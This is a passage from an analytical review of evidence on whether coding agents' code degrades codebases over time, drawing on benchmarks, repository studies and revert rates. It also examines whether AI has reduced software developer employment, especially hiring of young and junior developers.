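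Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as redundant as the code in 473 human-written Python repositories, and it got worse faster. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their first versions but did not slow the decline.

This is good evidence that agents' code becomes untidy when nobody cleans it up. It doesn't show that the untidiness caused the failures, since the later steps may have been harder. CodeThread gives a reason to doubt that it did, because complexity and length did not predict where agents would fail.

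*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of real projects instead. In each task, agents had to bring an old version of a program up to the standard of a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent read the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another changed the code, for up to 20 rounds. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and the published release that *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses has 226.

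Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Access to test results did not stop agents from breaking things, although Chen and colleagues also counted faults that agents repaired in a later round. On the tasks that agents solved, 15 of the 20 models followed simple style rules better than the human developers did, but all 20 did worse on a broader index of maintainability.

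Scores improved quickly, however. Each company's newer models always outscored its older ones, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. Like METR's maintainer study, SWE-CI therefore probably understates what the best agents can do now.

### When a person makes the next change

The experiments described so far on later changes measure how hard the code is for agents to work with, and people may find different things difficult. An agent usually has to relearn the code in each session, so it loses little if another agent wrote it. A developer who wrote the code would remember it. Wordy code also slows people down more than agents.

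*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial with people. Its 151 participants, 95% professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature, about half with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to maintain, those who received AI-assisted code should have taken longer or produced worse code than the others.

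People who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who received code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the final code, which they measured with an automatic score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

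The trial can rule out a large effect more confidently than a small one. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all the participants did not finish in a single session, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates. The people who used AI in the first phase had chosen to, and more of them were beginners in Java, which could have made the AI-assisted code slightly worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

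The larger problem is that the trial took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and a person guided nearly every change. The program was also small enough for a newcomer to understand in an afternoon. Borg and colleagues used only solutions that had passed their acceptance tests, so their result resembles SWE-Maintain's finding for inherited code that still worked. But we can infer little from it about a million lines of agent-written code that nobody has read.

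In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who had used an agent understood less of their own programs afterwards. A company could therefore have code that passes every measure of maintainability but no one who knows how to change it.

How hard code is for people to work with matters most when agents fail. In SWE-Maintain, agents that built on the developers' code left about 66 of every 100 later tasks unsolved or with a broken test. When they built on their own code, they left about 80. A developer who had to finish or repair all of these would have about a fifth more tasks, and more of the code would be unfamiliar. Better models would leave fewer tasks, but these would probably be the hardest ones, where a person most needs to understand the program.

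A direct test would randomly assign professional developers either a human-written or an agent-written version of the same large program, and time them as they changed it without AI. Patel and colleagues considered adding such a comparison to CodeThread, but it would have required recruiting many developers.

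## What happens to real codebases after agents are adopted?

Experiments on inherited code follow an agent through a handful of changes, whereas public repositories record every change to thousands of real projects. Researchers can use these records to study the months after developers adopted agents. They can measure code complexity, duplication, warnings from automatic checkers, later edits and bug fixes. All of these give some indication of maintainability, but none measures how long a developer would need to make the next change.

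### What each measure captures

A static analyser reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as an invoice function that catches an error and then ignores it. Some warnings are false alarms, but when Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked 99 of them by hand in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, they judged about 86% to be real problems. An analyser also misses most design mistakes. It would not flag the extra column for euros, because adding a column breaks no rule.

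A codebase's complexity score is a total, so almost any new feature raises it, even a well-written one. SonarQube, the analyser in several of these studies, also misses some duplication, because it usually counts code as duplicated only when at least ten statements in a row or 100 tokens are identical. If an agent writes a second rounding function with different code from the first, SonarQube doesn't count it.

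How often code is later edited is an ambiguous measure of its maintainability. A line that nobody touches for a year may be correct, unused, or so confusing that developers work around it. Bug fixes come closest to measuring real harm, but researchers usually identify them from commit messages, and developers who look harder for bugs will fix more of them.

It is also unclear how much these scores matter to agents, since CodeThread found that length and complexity did not predict where agents would fail. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made pairs of repositories that behaved alike but differed in complexity and rule violations. Over 660 trials, Claude Code succeeded equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so the finding that clean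 code does not raise the success rate does not favor the company. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests by agents, AI reviewers took more turns over unhealthy code but made no more comments. Untidy code seems to make agents' work more expensive without making it less successful, though it may still slow people down.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

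The best-known field study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), matched 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similarly active projects in the same languages that did not adopt it. Developers can add a file to a repository that tells Cursor how to behave there, and the study treated the first appearance of that file as the date of adoption. It then used a difference-in-differences design, as Chen and Stratton did for firms. This study is separate from the later one of 802 developers at one company.

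In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. After two months, neither gain was significant. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 28.6%, while commits did not clearly change. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Duplication did not change significantly.

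Some of this increase reflects larger codebases. When He and colleagues controlled more strongly for size in a second model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Adopters therefore had about as many warnings as other projects that grew equally fast. Their complexity was still about 9% higher, which suggests that the code itself was somewhat more complicated.

The second model also estimates whether complexity slows later work. Lines added in the following month vary with complexity to the power of −0.718, so doubling complexity cuts them by 1 − 2^(−0.718), or 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, but that is the gain from halving complexity.) A 41.6% rise in complexity would cut lines added by about 22%, which is too little to explain why the gain vanished. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the model's estimated boost from Cursor.

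He and colleagues suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off. In months when developers edited their Cursor instructions, which suggests they were still using it, output stayed above normal, but warnings and complexity also rose more than in other months. The data therefore fit a lasting trade of quality for speed among committed users better than a brief burst of speed followed by collapse.

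Most of these projects were small, and half had no more than three contributors. Many adopted Cursor before it made its agent the default in February 2025, though the main results were similar for later adopters. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, such as Copilot or a chatbot. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding Cursor to the usual practice of the time, rather than the difference between using AI and using none.

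### When an agent is the first AI tool

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the same method to a wider range of agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (January 2026). They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and kept only projects with at least ten such pull requests. Of these, 401 showed no sign of using an AI code editor, such as Cursor, and another 117 had used one before their first agent. Each group had its own comparison projects with the same history of AI editor use, 606 for the first and 73 for the second.

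| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Already using an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36.3% more | 3.1% more (not significant) |
| Lines added | 76.6% more | 6.3% fewer (not significant) |
| Warnings | 17.7% more | 19.0% more (not significant) |
| Complexity | 34.9% higher | 42.9% higher |
| Duplicated lines | 7.9% more (not significant) | 0.9% fewer (not significant) |

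Projects new to AI also kept their gains longer than the Cursor adopters. Six months after adoption, they were still adding far more lines than expected from the comparison projects. Projects that already had an AI editor saw a small rise for about three months, but by the sixth month their output was below the expected level.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that projects which already use AI get little extra speed from agents. But the projects with AI editors were also more popular and received more pull requests than those new to AI, so they may have had more trouble reviewing and merging the agents' work. Their code was also unusually complex two months before they adopted their first agent, so agents can't have caused all of the later difference. The estimates for the projects with AI editors are also much less certain than those for the projects new to AI, because they rely on only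 73 comparison projects.

Neither study measured finished features, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied produced more code without a clear rise in completed work. The 76.6% increase in lines is therefore an upper estimate of what these projects gained, and the real gain was probably smaller.

### Larger programs or worse ones?

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) show in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* that dividing the number of problems by the amount of code, a natural way to allow for growth, can mislead. They studied 151 Java projects, 74 of which had adopted agents, for six months before and after adoption. They counted architectural smells, which are signs of poorly structured dependencies between the parts of a program. In one common smell, two packages depend on each other, so a developer can't change either alone.

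After adoption, the density of smells fell by 6.7% because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells barely changed. Chance could easily explain the estimated 1.1% rise in smells. Suppose the accounting program has 300 smells in 100,000 lines, or 3 per thousand. If agents add 12,800 lines and no smells, the density falls to about 2.7 per thousand, even though all 300 smells remain.

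The result still mildly favours agents, because their code did not clearly increase structural problems over six months, even though the projects grew. Larsen and Moghaddam had expected an increase, given the earlier findings on complexity. Both results can be true, because a function can become more tangled inside without creating new dependencies between packages. Six months may also be too short to show an increase, since structural problems tend to build up slowly.

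How a project manages its agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grades projects by how thoroughly they write down instructions for agents in the repository. In projects with the least guidance, complexity and warnings kept rising after adoption. In those with more, they rose at first and then levelled off. The projects that coordinated agents most elaborately, which are the most like one developer directing a team of agents, were a partial exception. Their share of duplicated lines rose by 31.4%, although their complexity did not rise significantly. Written rules may therefore limit some kinds of decay while duplicated code still accumulates. Teams that write careful instructions may also differ from others in other ways, so adding an instruction file may not bring the same benefit elsewhere.

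### How often people have to repair agents' code

Codebase totals combine code written by agents with code written by people. Other researchers track individual files, lines or pull requests to compare the two within the same projects.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, sampled 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in 100 popular repositories, and followed each file for at least six months. In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of later commits to people's files. That comes to 0.36 fixes per agent file and 0.56 per human file.

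This result favors agents, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some files may rarely be used. Agents may also get different work. If people write the payment code and agents write the settings page, people's files will need more fixes even if both write equally well.

Reverts, which undo a change, are a stronger sign that something went wrong. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a September study of 37,623 pull requests, counted reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The rate was 11.5% for people and, among agents, ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan found reverts by searching commit messages for the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of them may have undone a different change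 to the same file.

Kraishan concludes that the feared technical debt has not appeared in this period, partly because agents' code needed no more follow-up work per changed line. For Claude Code, this evidence has the same weakness as the density of smells, since dividing by changed lines favors large pull requests. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, while a person's changed 52. Three follow-up commits therefore amount to 0.6 per hundred changed lines for Claude Code and 5.8 for a person. The reported medians are 0.5 and 5.3, so pull request size could explain nearly all of the difference. Without dividing by size, Claude Code's follow-up work was only negligibly lower than people's.

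*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a stricter test. It looked for later pull requests that repaired the specific change an earlier one had made, and people and an AI judge verified the matches. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). If a company merged 1,000 pull requests from agents, it would need about 13 more repairs in the first month than if people had written them. That is a small burden compared with reviewing the 1,000 pull requests, unless some of the faults are serious.

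*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines were changed or deleted at about the same rate as people's, but corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' commits also introduced 1.5 times as many severe security warnings per line as people's did.

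Xia and Miller also found that a rise of ten percentage points in agents' share of a codebase was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was corrective. Agents' code needed relatively more upkeep in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Neither finding establishes causation, since busy or careless teams may both skip reviews and give agents harder work. But the second is a reason for caution for companies that want to drop human review because it is a bottleneck.

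### Who does the repairs?

The argument that agents will do their own upkeep depends on who makes these later changes. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about 70% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests came from the agent that had submitted the original. Xia and Miller's result falls between these two. They found that people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines.

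The studies disagree partly because they count different work. Sawada and colleagues included every kind of later commit, from new features to documentation, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only repairs soon after a merge, when the agent may still be working on the task. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex, because it does not appear as the author of its commits. If a developer has an agent write a change and commits it under their own name, the commit looks human, so the 83% attributed to humans is probably too high. Even when an agent makes the repair, a person may have noticed the fault, described it and reviewed the fix.

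### One dataset, 88 answers

These results can depend on small choices in how researchers count. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed about 649,000 lines in 215 repositories and found that agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to be changed at any given time. But this held only when each pull request counted equally, and the difference was not significant when each line did.

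To explain why, they give the example of 100 pull requests submitted by people. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. Third-party code that developers had copied into their repositories caused a similar problem. It made up 34% of people's lines but less than 4% of agents', and including it raised the share of human lines that later changed from 30% to 50%.

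In November, the same researchers analysed these lines in 88 ways for *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). In almost every analysis, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, did not change sooner than code written by people. The result for Devin depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. When they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project, it changed sooner in only 3, no more than chance would produce.

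Rahman and colleagues also ran five published designs on their own data, including those of Sawada, Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri, and Xia and Miller. In each case, changing one choice changed the result. The higher rate of corrective changes that Xia and Miller found depended on how they identified bug fixes. The finding of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues has somewhat better support, because people and an AI judge checked the fixes, but its lower bound is only 10% above no difference. It is therefore plausible that code from the agents of 2025 was repaired modestly more often early on, but the claim that projects soon throw agents' code away has little support.

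### Faults in real projects

Averages also don't show how much harm a single fault can do. Liu and colleagues examined 302,600 commits attributed to AI tools in 6,299 repositories, and ran analysers on the code before and after each one. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Overall, the commits removed slightly more code smells (signs of poor style or structure) than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Nearly 23% of the problems they introduced remained in the latest version of the code. Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on people's commits, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would have done better.

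The researchers traced several faults to particular commits. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, which would crash any program that reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands. That code stayed in the repository for several weeks. In Intel's librealsense, which runs depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a performance test with a named constant that it never defined. The test failed with an error, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

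Two of these three faults were undefined names, which ordinary analysers can find in seconds, so the projects could have caught them before merging without anyone reading more code. The database fault was harder to judge because its danger depended on who could control the table name. The repositories show when maintainers repaired each fault but not how many users it affected.

### Which agents and which projects?

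Most of the code in these comparisons came from agents that are now old. Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri, Sawada and Rahman all drew on AIDev, whose agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, still before the models of late 2026. Better agents may leave fewer faults, but teams that trust them more may give them harder work and review it less.

Volunteers on open-source projects can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, which may be why the gains from Cursor faded so quickly. A company can require its developers to keep using agents, and it can also require tests and reviews. Companies could therefore gain more code from agents than open-source projects did, with less decline in quality.

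AI use is also hard to detect in a repository. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. An agent had made substantial changes in 89% of them, while 6% were entirely human work. AI may also have written some of the code credited to people, as in Awan's comparison. A finding of no difference between agent and human code is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

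*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would avoid some of these problems. The researchers, who published their design before collecting results, will take problems that developers solved before 2021, restore each codebase to its earlier state and have agents solve the same problems. They will then compare the two solutions and add up the differences from release to release. This removes the doubt about who wrote the code and whether agents got easier tasks. But the design assumes that each change adds debt independently of the others, and the researchers still plan to measure that debt with static analysers.

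## Has AI reduced the number of jobs for developers?

The number of developers companies need depends on how much more software customers buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means purchases rise by about 1.5% when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that output per developer rises A times, that the price of software falls in step to 1/A of its old level, and that the elasticity is e. Customers then buy A^e times as much software. Each developer makes A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

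A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If output per developer triples and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 1.73 times as much software, and an industry that had 100 developers needs 58. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 5.2 times as much, and the industry needs 173. If it is exactly 1, employment stays the same.

The formula assumes that companies pass all their savings on to customers, that e is the same at every price, and that developers' pay is the only cost. The last assumption matters a lot. Suppose developers' pay makes up half the price of accounting software, and sales, support and computers make up the rest. If output per developer triples, the price falls by only a third. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.84 times as much, and the industry needs 61 developers rather than 173. It would keep all 100 only if the elasticity were about 2.7.

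There seems to be no reliable estimate of e for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats it as an open question whether cheaper production will increase demand more than proportionately. The closest evidence is in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), by the Boston University economist Bessen. US software output per developer, adjusted for inflation, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, e would be between 1.5 and 2.3. The true figure is probably lower, because people also bought more software for other reasons, such as the spread of smartphones.

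The elasticity can also fall over time. In Bessen's example, machines made cloth far cheaper during the 19th century, and textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer led to many more sales. Fortune (2026) adds that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew. Bessen thinks demand for software is still far from saturated, and doubts that a 50% gain in productivity would cut developers' jobs when larger past gains did not.

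### Employment and job postings

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities are most advanced. If AI is reducing employment in any profession, the decline should therefore appear early in software engineering.

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Official statistics list "computer programmers" as a separate occupation. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) reports that developers made up 1.37% of US employment in 2022 and programmers 0.29%. Bessen notes that the number of people with the title of programmer has been falling for decades, so that decline began long before coding agents.

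Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, combined these two occupations with others that rely on programming, such as web developers and database administrators. This group of "coders" had about 5.8 million jobs in late 2022. Its employment grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown about 1% a year since. At that rate, the whole group would have gained fewer than 200,000 jobs by early 2026, less than Bessen's figure for developers alone. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but the other coding occupations seem to have shrunk. Some of this may be a change of job title, since Crane and Soto find that people who call themselves software developers mostly do hands-on coding.

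Coders might have done badly after 2022 simply because they worked in industries that did badly. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's staff. Even with this adjustment, coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it, which amounts to about 500,000 fewer jobs over three years.

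Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people concerned would have found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding. The estimate also depends on whom they count as coders. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, the slowdown was no longer statistically significant in about half of their tests. It is also unclear when the slowdown began. On their chart the gap widens noticeably only in mid-2024, but a statistical test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

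Job postings fell much further than employment. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed showing that openings for software developers fell by more than 50% over 2022 and 2023, were mostly flat from 2024, and had edged up by early 2026. Most of the fall therefore came before coding agents were in wide use, and postings did not fall again as agents spread. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that postings also show a weaker market for junior software roles, but warns that they reflect general hiring conditions as well as AI.

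### Young workers in payroll records

Government surveys include too few people to track young workers in a single occupation reliably. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, instead used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same US firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people at any time. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could do.

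The study first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups, employment of people the same age rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the most exposed occupations had 89 at the end, compared with the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other groups. This shortfall of 19% is up from 15% in July 2025.

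Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more departures. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software.

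Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly worked with Claude. This is some evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason for a general slump to affect the two groups of occupations differently.

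The 19% shortfall covers all of the most exposed occupations, which include accountants, receptionists and customer service staff as well as developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, shows developers separately. In July 2026 it showed large declines in employment since ChatGPT's release for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the older ones. *Vibe Coding* cites an earlier version of the study, in which employment of junior developers was 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025.

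### Other explanations for the decline

The decline may have causes other than AI. Before ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline, and they tested several other explanations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after they allowed for each factor.

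| Factor allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | 17.3 points |
| Share of postings offering remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 points (not significant) |

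Higher interest rates could reduce hiring by making it costlier for companies to borrow and expand. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, points to two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve shifted toward higher rates but before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also find that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. But they concede their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

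Pandemic over-hiring would explain a return to normal, but not a fall below it. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen 17 or 18 points behind. The results also barely change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and change only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

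That second test shows that young workers in other exposed jobs also fell behind, so the pattern isn't due only to technology companies. But it excludes developers, so it can't show whether their decline came from AI or from earlier over-hiring.

The same applies to the 2022 tax change, which required US companies to spread the deduction of research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues again reply that their results hold without technology firms. Crane and Soto ran a more relevant test, looking at coders in industries that employ relatively few of them, where the tax change should have mattered less. The slowdown there was about as large, at 3 points a year. They consider this encouraging but not conclusive. The few studies of how the tax change affected research spending have produced conflicting results.

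Companies could also have moved junior work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as receptionist and bank teller. Again, this is better evidence about other occupations than about programming, which people can mostly do from anywhere.

Allowing for education reduces the gap the most. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so something that harmed young graduates in general, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. But AI may affect graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. In that case, allowing for education would remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

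The sample may also exaggerate the gap. By 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the dashboard attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI.

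### When firms adopted Copilot

A better test would compare similar firms that began using AI at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) makes this comparison for GitHub Copilot. Large companies must put new software through legal, security and purchasing checks, which are easiest to arrange when a contract is already due for review. All 5,414 firms in the study had GitHub contracts, with review dates already set, before GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. A firm with a review in February therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, although neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

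A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. Most firms would have made the same choice about Copilot without the review, so the 7.6% average understates Copilot's effect on firms that adopted it because of the review. For those firms, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

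Most of this decline was in the hiring of junior software engineers, which fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Junior hiring held up better in technical jobs that involve less coding. The firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not shrink measurably in the first year. This fits with Chen and Stratton, who found no significant effect on engineering employment after firms adopted agents but could not rule out a moderate decline.

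A hiring cut of this size would eventually cause a noticeable drop in total staff if it lasted. The average firm in the sample had roughly 1,000 technical employees. If it hired 16 fewer people a quarter and departures stayed the same, its technical staff would shrink by about 6% in a year.

Copilot's effect on juniors is surprising because they gained the most speed from it in earlier trials. But a tool that makes junior developers faster can still reduce demand for them if it makes their tasks so quick that experienced developers no longer need to delegate them. The firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Outside hires into these positions fell by about 13%, but the number filled internally did not change. Knowledge of the firm's own software may therefore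 have become more valuable, as Naur's account of programming would predict.

Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence that AI has reduced hiring of junior developers, but they also conclude that broader economic conditions account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. They found no shift of hiring towards India, where the firms they studied most often send engineering work, and their estimates suggest that hiring may have slowed more there.

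The result is limited to large firms, and the juniors they did not hire may have found jobs at smaller ones. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it. The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Agents take over whole tasks, so they could reduce hiring more, or lead firms to start projects that need more people.

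### Jobs that nobody was hired to fill

The same pattern may extend well beyond programming. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote; employers had never hired them.

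The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. It is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the Copilot study, but it shows why layoff announcements are a poor guide to changes in employment, since a company can shrink without announcing layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

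Slow hiring hurts young people even when AI isn't the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. A new graduate needs to be hired, while an experienced developer can stay in an existing job until hiring recovers. This could explain some of the gap between young and older workers, particularly in jobs that people enter after university. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

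### What employers said and did

Some employers say AI has changed how many engineers they need. In December 2024, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said it would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its engineers more than 30% more productive. The large job cut he described the following September was in customer support, which went from about 9,000 people to 5,000 as AI agents took over conversations with customers. Salesforce sells such agents, so these statements also promoted its product.

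IBM, by contrast, says it is hiring more developers. In 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to replace thousands of back-office jobs and slowed hiring for them. Two years later he said that AI had replaced a few hundred people in human resources, and that IBM had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 the company said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for software development. It had rewritten those jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

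Companies that predict more work for engineers can also have a financial interest in that prediction. GitLab sells software for managing code and generally earns more when its customers employ more developers. In May 2026, Willison advised readers to be sceptical of GitLab's view that agents would make software engineering grow, because the company's share price had fallen from about $52 to $26 in a year.

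None of these statements shows how many engineers a company would have employed without AI. A firm that wants to cut costs anyway may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, and one that has just stopped hiring may not yet know whether it can manage without new staff. Crane and Soto point out that if hiring and firing are expensive, a company that expects AI to replace staff may freeze recruitment before productivity has risen. A hiring freeze is therefore evidence of what managers expect, and they may have to reverse it if productivity doesn't rise.

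### Who will supervise the agents later?

The developers who now direct agents mostly learned to specify work and judge designs by spending years on easier tasks, such as fixing small bugs, while senior colleagues reviewed their code. Agents are now good at many of those tasks. If companies stop hiring juniors to do them, they save money now but train fewer of the senior developers they will need later.

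The payroll study gives some support for this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. AI may be replacing what graduates know when they start work, while increasing the value of what they would have learned on the job. This is only a correlation, and the result for young workers disappears when the researchers control for education.

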